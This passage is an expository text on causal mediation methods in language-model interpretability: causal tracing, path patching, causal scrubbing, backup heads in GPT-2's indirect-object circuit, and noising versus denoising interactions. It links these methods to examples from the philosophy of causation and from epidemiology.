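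They also found that the separate effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small sum to 4.0, while patching all of them together has an effect of 112.3, and they concluded that neurons act synergistically. Some of this gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If a hundred neurons each raise the ratio by 4 percent, their separate effects sum to 4, but together they multiply the ratio by about 50, even when each neuron's contribution to the logit difference doesn't depend on the others.

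The experiments on attention heads used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" would describe the nurse and "was screaming" the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediators were each head's attention weights on earlier words. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that increases the effect most, needed only 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to match the effect of patching them all. The first six heads it chose were all in layers 4 and 5.

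That is evidence of where the effect is concentrated, but it does not show that the other 134 heads are irrelevant. Many heads reduce the effect, so the total that the ten heads match already includes some cancellation. Vig and colleagues also dropped prompts with a negative or small total effect, which left 87 of 160 for this model, so their result applies to prompts where the model shows the bias. The average total effect is 0.249 on those 87 prompts and 0.115 on all 160.

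### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to factual recall in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". For the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer predicts the answer, "Seattle". The total effect is the drop in the probability of the right answer. The indirect effect of an activation is how much of that probability returns when the researcher repeats the noisy run with that activation restored to its clean value.

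Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP and 1.6 for attention. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then tested this by editing the weights of one such MLP layer.

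The 8.7 points are almost half the total effect, but they are not layer 15's separate contribution to it, because the vector at layer 16 is computed largely from the one at layer 15. Restoring either vector restores much of the same information, so the effects of successive layers can add up to more than the total. A denoising result also shows only that an activation helps recover the answer when the information about the subject is damaged. In the worked example, that effect was 2, while removing the component from an intact run caused a drop of 5.

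### Choosing the mediator

All of these definitions take the mediator as given. Epidemiologists usually choose one that already has a meaning, such as blood pressure, but they can still choose badly. Robins and Richardson warn about studies that replace a detailed variable with a coarse one. If the mediator is "has hypertension", an intervention that gives someone hypertension could produce many different blood pressures, so $Y(a,m)$ may have no definite value.

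An activation in a network always has an exact value but rarely has a known meaning, and there are many possible mediators to choose from. Vig and colleagues used coordinates and attention weights. Meng and colleagues used whole vectors at one position and the outputs of MLP and attention layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add the latents of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a set of features, its latents, and reconstructs each activation from a small number of them.

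The choice of mediator can decide the result. If the mediator is the residual stream after some layer at every position, its indirect effect equals the total effect, because later layers receive no other input. This is true of any transformer, so finding it doesn't show how a particular one works. A mediator can also be too small to show an effect. Suppose $M$ in the worked example is the product of two activations, $M_1$ and $M_2$, both 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input. Patching either one alone leaves the product at 0 and has no effect, while patching both gives the full indirect effect of 2.

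A set of 144 heads has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ different subsets, which is too many to test. Mueller and colleagues therefore sort interpretability research by the kind of mediator it uses and by how it searches for the ones that matter. They argue that the best choice depends on the purpose of the research, and they call for researchers to discover new kinds of mediator. A set of heads may be enough for someone who only wants to reduce a bias, whatever else those heads do. But a claim about how the model represents gender needs a mediator that carries gender and little else, and we have no reason to expect that of a head or a single coordinate.

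## Path-specific effects and path patching

Patching an attention head, like deleting it, measures the head's combined effect on the output through every path. Pearl defined path-specific effects, which separate these paths, in the 2001 paper that introduced natural effects. A path-specific effect is the effect transmitted along a chosen set of paths while all other paths carry the values they would have under the reference condition.

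Pearl's example has four variables. Without the background noise, they are

$$z = f_Z(x),\qquad w = f_W(z, x),\qquad y = f_Y(z, w).$$

Suppose we want the effect of $X$ that travels along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Holding $Z$ or $W$ fixed would block that path, so Pearl changes what each equation reads instead. Let $x^*$ be the reference value and $z^* = f_Z(x^*)$. The equation for $W$ now reads $x^*$ in place of $x$, and the equation for $Y$ reads $z^*$ in place of $z$. The effect is

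$$f_Y\big(z^*,\, f_W(f_Z(x),\, x^*)\big) - f_Y\big(z^*,\, f_W(z^*,\, x^*)\big).$$

In the first term, $Z$ has two values, since $W$ receives $f_Z(x)$ and $Y$ receives $z^*$. No do-operation on the original model can produce this, because a do-operation gives a variable one value for everything downstream.

### The recanting witness

Pearl reported that experiments on people cannot determine this effect, even with no hidden common causes, and left open which path-specific effects such experiments can determine. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl answered that question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). In their example, the AIDS drug AZT causes pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly.

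One path-specific effect is the effect AZT would have on survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Survival then depends directly on the pneumonia a patient gets with AZT, while the antibiotics depend on the pneumonia the same patient would have had without it. Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. In general, the treatment affects a recanting witness along a chosen path, and the recanting witness affects the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one. Avin and colleagues proved that, without hidden common causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Experiments can determine the corresponding effect for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

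Some invented numbers, adapted from their proof, show what goes wrong. Suppose a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. Everyone with pneumonia takes antibiotics, and without them it is fatal. Now compare two populations:

- In the first, a third of patients get pneumonia either way, a third get it only with AZT, and a third never get it.
- In the second, two thirds get it only with AZT, and a third get it only without AZT.

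Any randomized trial would give the same results in both populations, including a trial that also assigns the antibiotics. But if patients got AZT and took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, those who get pneumonia only with AZT would die. They make up one third of the first population and two thirds of the second. Trials show how many patients get pneumonia under each condition, but not whether the same patients get it under both.

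Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. In other models, the problem is hard to avoid. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) considers a treatment that changes a variable $L$, which influences both the mediator and the outcome. $L$ is then a recanting witness for the whole effect through the mediator. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) rebuilds the theory around questions that future randomized trials could test, and proves that the new theory stays closely tied to the counterfactual approach except when there is a recanting witness.

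### Copying the shared node

A researcher studying a neural network can run it on both inputs to find both values of the shared variable, then give each later component whichever value the question requires. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, which fully explain how any valid input becomes an output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this with an operation they call Treeify. Wherever several later components read the same node, Treeify gives each of them its own copy of the node and of everything upstream. The result is a tree with one copy of the input for every path. Their two-layer network $G(x) = f_1(f_0(x)+x) + f_0(x) + x$ has four paths, so it becomes

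$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

When all four inputs are equal, $G_T$ gives the same output as $G$. To patch one path, the researcher changes only its input.

Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with base input 1 and source input 0. The ordinary output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$ on the base input and 0 on the source input.

| What takes its source value | Output | Change |
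|---|---|---|
| Node $f_1$ | $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$ | 9 |
| Path $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ | $(0+1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 4$ | 8 |
| Path $x \to f_1$, skipping $f_0$ | $(2+0)^2 + 2 + 1 = 7$ | 5 |
| Node $f_0$ | $(0+1)^2 + 0 + 1 = 2$ | 10 |

In the second row, $f_0$ is a recanting witness because $f_1$ receives 0 from it while the final sum receives 2. The last row gives a breakdown that a node patch hides, with 8 of the change of 10 coming through $f_1$ and 2 coming from what $f_0$ adds directly to the output.

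The two paths into $f_1$ have separate effects of 8 and 5, which sum to 13, but patching both changes the output by only 9. Expanding the square gives $(2+1)^2 = 4 + 1 + 4$, where the last 4 is the product term. Patching either path removes the product term, so the sum of the separate effects counts it twice. Splitting a node's effect by path therefore doesn't eliminate interaction effects.

### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

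Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in a simpler form, with one attention head as the sender and one or more later components as receivers. Their base input is an ordinary indirect-object prompt, and the source input has the same wording with three unrelated names. After storing the activations from both, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the base input with the sender set to its source value and every other head frozen at its base value. The MLP layers recompute. Record what the receiver would now read.
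2. Run the base input again, overwriting only what the receiver reads with the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

The drop in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures how much the connection matters. Freezing the other heads removes every route through them, but a "direct" connection can still run through MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues treated as black boxes. These layers contribute to the task, since the model fails at it when all of them after the first are ablated.

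An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key from each position it can attend to. It then copies information, called values, from the positions with high weights. A path can enter the head through its queries, keys or values.

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three heads in layers 9 and 10 had large direct effects in favour of "Mary". These heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them name movers and next asked which heads affect their queries. Repeating this step produced a circuit of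 26 heads:

| Group | Heads | Paths that revealed them | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | to the logits | copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 2 | to the logits | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | to the name movers' queries | reduce attention to the repeated name |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys | detect that a name has occurred before |
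| Induction heads | 4 | to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys | detect the repetition by way of the word after the first occurrence |
| Previous token heads | 2 | to the induction heads' keys | record at each word which word came before it |
| Backup name movers | 8 | to the logits, after ablation of the name movers | replace the name movers when those are missing |

The tracing also helps answer whether the model detects the repetition at the second "John" and passes on the result, or passes on the name for a later comparison, which plain activation patching left open. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences, some changing the repeated name and others its position in the opening clause. The logit difference was close to $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$, where $P$ is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1 if the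 name information is intact, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if the name is unrelated. So the model does both, but the position of the first "John" matters more than the name.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit but left the MLP layers in place, 87 percent of the logit difference remained. If the model relies on detecting repetition, as the circuit implies, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the extra sentence repeated the other name instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the control sentence makes them good evidence that the model uses repetition.

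### Testing a set of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for connections, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use it to test a finished hypothesis about which paths matter. Their score compares the average unexplained effect (AUE), from patching all the other paths together, with the average total effect (ATE) of swapping the whole input:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}}{\mathrm{ATE}}.$$

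In the two-layer example, the total effect is 12. A hypothesis that omits only the path $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ leaves an effect of 8 unexplained, so it explains a third of the total. The score is 100 percent by definition if the hypothesis includes every path, and it is negative if the patch changes the output more than swapping the whole input does.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the test on induction, the continuation of a repeated phrase, in a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan". In the standard explanation, a previous token head marks "athan" as following "N". At the second "N", an induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies the token there. They first hypothesized that the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at their own position,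 read directly from the embedding, and that their keys depend only on the previous token head.

Tested separately, the claims about values, queries and keys explained 64.1, 48.7 and 53.3 percent. Together they explained 28.2 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then revised the hypothesis three times:

- Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so the induction heads could read a token through them as well as directly. Adding these paths raised the score to 48.6 percent.
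- Some first-layer heads attend to several recent tokens, which would let the model match longer phrases. Allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2 percent.
- The remaining errors were often on words that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in a profile of a bandleader. One of the two induction heads seemed to favour repeating such words even without a matching phrase before them. Adding the paths this would need raised the score to 73.5 percent.

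The third revision is the most informative because the test showed where the explanation failed, which led to the discovery of a second function for a head that already had a label. But every revision added paths, and a hypothesis with more paths rules out less, so the scores are hard to judge without considering how much each version leaves out.

A high score also doesn't show that the omitted paths are unused. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them explains 100 percent of the behaviour, although the network uses them all. Paths can also cancel. If $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$, then $x$ and $f_0(x)$ each matter alone, but their sum is close to zero. Because the test uses one source input for all the omitted paths, such a pair scores as unimportant. That is reasonable for the inputs tested, but the cancellation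 may fail on others.

### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information flows but not what the information is. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a test of both in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). In their method, a hypothesis is a small graph of meaningful steps and a rule that matches each step to part of the network.

Suppose a network takes three numbers, and someone proposes that activation $A$ records only whether the first number is greater than 3. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, swapping $A$ between the two runs shouldn't affect performance. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the hypothesis allows, working back from the output and choosing a random matching input at each step. It also replaces anything unimportant under the hypothesis with values from random inputs. Path patching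 would have left $A$ at its base value, so it could not have tested what $A$ records.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Its researchers hypothesized that two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The hypothesis scored 88 percent with added detail about how the first two heads get their information, 84 percent with added detail about the third instead, and 72 percent with both, so the explanation is roughly right but incomplete.

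The same group tested explanations of induction in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The simple explanation recovered 35 percent of the heads' contribution to performance, and later versions recovered up to 91 percent. These tests did not use the method's extra power, because the hypotheses specified only which paths matter. The 35 percent is not comparable with the 28.2 percent above, because the scrubbing test used text where induction is likely to help and compared average losses, so errors in opposite directions could cancel.

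Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the indirect-object paper, used scrubbing to test that circuit. The logit difference fell to 50 percent of its original value, and to 22 percent in a stricter version, compared with 87 percent under ablation. Variengien suggests that ablation did less damage because it replaced activations with averages rather than values from other prompts, and because it removed whole heads, which left every path among the remaining heads intact, including paths outside the explanation. The scrubbing results had a standard deviation larger than the mean, but Variengien concluded that many more paths matter than the circuit includes.

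Passing the test does not prove a hypothesis either. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which one an activation represents. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, wrote that the method had mainly contributed negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability. He suspects that few researchers adopted it partly because "it makes your explanations look bad". Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

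### The number of paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers, even without distinguishing token positions or queries, keys and values. Searching through all possible hypotheses is therefore infeasible, but testing one is still feasible because using a single source input lets the software compute shared parts once.

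Researchers therefore usually search one connection at a time. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 connections if queries, keys and values are counted separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines path patching for a single connection, the form that automated circuit searches use. Even this takes a lot of compute, according to *APP* (2025), which proposes pruning to speed it up.

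Another option is to train the network further so that its attention uses fewer connections, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does. Explaining 90 percent of the logit difference then took 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections, but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The resulting circuits describe the modified model, and the original may work differently.

Searching one connection at a time can also miss paths that matter only in combination. If either of two paths is enough to produce the answer, patching only one leaves the answer unchanged, and the search may discard both.

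## Redundant and interacting components

Causes that each suffice on their own have also long been a problem for the counterfactual theory of causation in philosophy. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event causally depends on another if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second. Ablation applies this test to a component by checking whether the model still shows the behaviour without it.

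Preemption is one problem for the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills the dictator. The second sees this and doesn't fire, but would have if the first had not. The first assassin clearly caused the death, yet the dictator would have died anyway.

In overdetermination, two causes operate at once. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the break doesn't depend on either rock individually.

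Lewis handled the case of the two assassins by counting an event as a cause if a chain of dependences links it to the effect. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, since by then the second assassin has decided not to fire, and the bullet's flight depends on the first assassin taking aim. Lewis set overdetermination aside because people have no firm intuitions about it.

Chains of dependence do not always identify a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl discuss a house that burns down in one fire just before a second fire would have reached it. The second fire would have destroyed the house even if the first had gone out on the way, so no chain of dependence leads from the first fire to the loss of the house.

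### Halpern and Pearl's repair

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, require only that the effect depend on its cause under some contingency. Suppose a fire destroys a house shortly before a second fire would have. If firefighters had arrived between the two, the house would have survived without the first fire, so the first fire can count as a cause. But if every contingency were allowed, the second fire would count too, because the loss of the house depends on it if the first never started. Halpern and Pearl therefore try to exclude contingencies that interfere with the causal process actually at work.

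Stating this exclusion precisely proved difficult, and Halpern revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The revised version, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts, lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. For the assassins, let $A$ and $B$ be 1 if the first and second assassin fire, and let $D$ be 1 if the dictator dies:

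$$B = 1 - A,\qquad D = \max(A, B).$$

In the actual case, $A=1$, $B=0$ and $D=1$. Setting $A$ to 0 makes the second assassin fire, so $D$ stays at 1. Setting $A$ to 0 while holding $B$ at its actual value of 0 gives $D=0$, so the first shot was a cause. With the rocks, removing the other throw while holding Billy's at its actual value changes nothing, because his rock still breaks the bottle. The bottle survives only if both throws are removed, so the revised definition treats the pair as the cause and each throw as part of that cause.

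Andreas and Guenther (2022) object that the strategy behind such repairs gives the wrong answer in other cases, including switches. Suppose a railway switch sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If we hold the right track empty, as it actually was, the train's arrival depends on the switch. Most people would deny that the switch caused the arrival, but the equations have the same form as those for the assassins.

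### Backup heads

Aaron Mueller brought these cases to interpretability in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. If either of two neurons is enough to push a third close to its maximum, removing just one hardly changes the third. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated this simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one has a measurable effect.

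But researchers had already found preemption in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues noticed that most types of head in the circuit came in several copies. To check whether they had missed any name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output, they knocked out all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

They then repeated path patching with the name movers disabled and identified the backup name movers as the eight heads that now had the largest direct effects on the logits. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

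The original path patching missed the backups because it froze all other heads at their ordinary values while changing one. The revised definition treats the second assassin the same way. Path patching identified the name movers as causes, while the group knockout let the backups respond and showed that the model could work without the name movers. Both results are correct, but a claim that the model "depends on" the name movers fits only the first.

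Backups also weaken a common test of a circuit, which is whether it reproduces the behaviour, because a circuit can pass without including them. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still perform alike. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But using a greedy search, they found sets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

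Compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which backups made up for about 70 percent of a lost component's contribution. The remaining 30 percent is often enough for a search to find the original component, but the search will underestimate its importance and can still miss the backup. Mueller argues that even a few misses can matter in a large network, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the misses would then hide some kinds of features more than others.

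Networks can also contain causal chains like Lewis's. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder does not save the hiker's life. Similarly, one component can strongly affect a second, and the second can affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will miss components like the first.

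Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to it. Mueller reran the search using this feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit contained earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Including every such local dependence would make a circuit unreadable, so Mueller suggests testing on more varied data and keeping the dependences that explain the most.

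### AND, OR and the interaction term

Heimersheim and Nanda explain how redundancy affects the two directions of patching, noising and denoising. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ are both on for the clean input and off for the corrupted one. If the output needs both of them (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still off. If either is enough (an OR gate), denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary in the clean run, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient in the corrupted run.

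VanderWeele's interaction term measures the difference between the two. Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted input and $M$ the component's activation. Subtracting the denoising effect, $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, from the noising effect, $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, gives

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a',M(a)) - Y(a,M(a')) + Y(a').$$

In the earlier example, $Y = 2M + A + 3AM$, this term is $6 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 3$, the difference between the noising effect of 5 and the denoising effect of 2. In epidemiology, such a term could capture the extra harm that arises when smoking both raises blood pressure and makes high blood pressure more dangerous. That harm requires both routes, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

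The same calculation gives the AND and OR cases different signs:

| Output | Denoising $A$ | Noising $A$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ OR $B$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $A + B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two directions agree only in the last row. Even so, *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, makes noising the default and calls denoising "the symmetric choice", although it also lists different uses for them.

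Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the difference between noising and denoising to sort connections in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. They tested the labels on the indirect-object task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. For ADDER connections, removing the second added substantially to the damage.

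OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, as expected if the heads back each other up, while AND connections tended to join heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify other gates, such as XOR, where the output is on if exactly one input is on. The labels also depend on the cutoffs. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will be labelled AND.

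### Interactions in the indirect-object circuit

Because noising includes the interaction term, it can rank components very differently from denoising. In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.10 to 0.996 across the settings they examined.

The detailed example is the indirect-object circuit, with 1,000 pairs of prompts. As in the original study, each corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for five heads and their ranks among all 144 heads in the model. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

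| Head | Role | Denoising (pure effect) | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

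L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but most of it disappears under noising because the rest of the network compensates. The network overcompensates for the loss of L9H6, so removing this name mover from an intact run improves performance. A researcher who used only noising would therefore class it as one of the most harmful heads in the model.

Denoising misses different heads from those that noising misses. Head L8H6 normally helps the name movers avoid the repeated name, but restoring its signal in a corrupted run does not help, because neither of the original names is there to copy. The top 26 heads by denoising include only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, while the top 26 by noising include all nine. But the four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 by denoising and only between 15 and 128 by noising.

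Groups of heads interact as well. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in an intact model, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit has been ablated.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so replacing all of them should leave the model with roughly equal logits for the two names. The intact model's average logit difference is about 3.6, so a drop of 3.68 brings it close to zero. Removing only the circuit makes the difference negative, because the remaining heads then push the output toward the wrong name. The importance of "the rest" of the network therefore has no single value, since even its sign depends on whether the circuit is working.

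### Curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in a component's output between the two inputs, and let $\delta_B$ be the change in everything else in the residual stream at the point where the component writes to it. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final output measure. Then

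$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs, and the maximum is over the same region. Second derivatives measure curvature, which is how much the effect of a step in one direction changes after a step in another. In the example $Y = 2M + A + 3AM$, the mixed second derivative is 3 and both $M$ and $A$ change by 1, so the interaction is 3.

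The interaction is zero if the component has the same output on both inputs, if nothing else changes, or if the two changes have additive effects. The effects are additive whenever $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant) over the region. Transformers generally aren't affine, because attention weights, normalization and the units in MLP layers are all nonlinear.

This helps explain why the problem may not appear in artificial test networks. Researchers often test their methods on networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench trains small transformers to implement a specified circuit. A compiler can give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and the compiled program doesn't need a backup for a step that already works. With little redundancy or curvature between the two runs, noising and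 denoising give nearly the same ranking, so a method can pass the test without being tried on a case where they disagree.

The bound also suggests reducing the interactions by using prompts that differ less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried this by replacing words with similar ones. The interactions almost vanished and the two rankings nearly matched, but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including L5H5, which noising had ranked second with the original prompts. The interactions shrank because the smaller change no longer tested what those heads do.

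### A diagnostic or an error?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate them. They follow Arfan Ikram and VanderWeele, who argued in 2015 that such interactions can have a clinical or biological meaning. The case for reporting them is strong because the interaction is a fact about the network, and both ways of ignoring it miss heads that matter. Computing it also takes little extra work, since anyone who has run both noising and denoising already has the four numbers needed.

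What the number diagnoses is less clear. A negative interaction suggests a backup, and the four heads that resemble name movers all have one. If they were backups for the name movers, they should matter more once the name movers are gone. Three of them hardly change, with shifts of at most 0.02. L10H2, which attends to both names equally, responds more, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. The negative name mover L10H7 responds more strongly still, going from −1.25 to 0.27, so some of the compensation comes from a head that stops working against the answer. (Wang and colleagues identified backups by their direct effects after replacing activations with averages, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing.)

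Positive interactions are ambiguous too. Induction heads have them because later heads depend on their signal. L10H7 has one because it does less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one, which does not involve an AND gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell these cases apart because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each head does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that other models may not divide into such clear groups. Effects also vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than its average.

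The interaction is therefore useful for showing that a single importance score is misleading, but less useful for explaining why. Finding the reason requires testing components together. In another GPT-2 small circuit, which predicts that a war starting in 1741 ended in a later year, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Testing all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is feasible, but there are 487,344 groups of three. Wang and colleagues found the backups without searching through all of these because they had already sorted the heads by function and knew which three to remove.

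## Choosing what replaces a removed activation

To remove a head from a network, a researcher has to replace its output with some other value, and the measured effect depends on that value. Philosophers of causation had already described this kind of problem. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, without knowing that one kind of cholesterol (LDL) causes the disease and another (HDL) prevents it.

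| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

With the proportions Spirtes and Scheines assume, 48 percent of the population has heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to "medium" could lower that to 10 percent or raise it to 80 percent, depending on which kind of cholesterol is high. They call this an ambiguous manipulation because the total does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

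A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would test only one drug and estimate only that drug's effect. Another drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines prefer to report the whole range of possible effects, or to answer "can't tell".

Whether a manipulation is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol give a 30 percent risk of heart disease, so the manipulation has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, and the effect on that disease still depends on how the total was reached.

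### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) uses surgery as an example. It writes $Y(a,k)$ for a patient's outcome under treatment $a$ given in version $k$, such as an operation by surgeon $k$. The usual notation $Y(a)$ assumes that $Y(a,k)=Y(a,k')$ for any two surgeons $k$ and $k'$.

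If surgeons differ in skill, that assumption is false, but the question may still have an answer. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon may want to know the average effect across the surgeons who might operate, which is well defined given how often each one operates. Likewise, an intervention on cholesterol that produced the two kinds of medium total in the population's ratio of three to eight would give a 61 percent risk.

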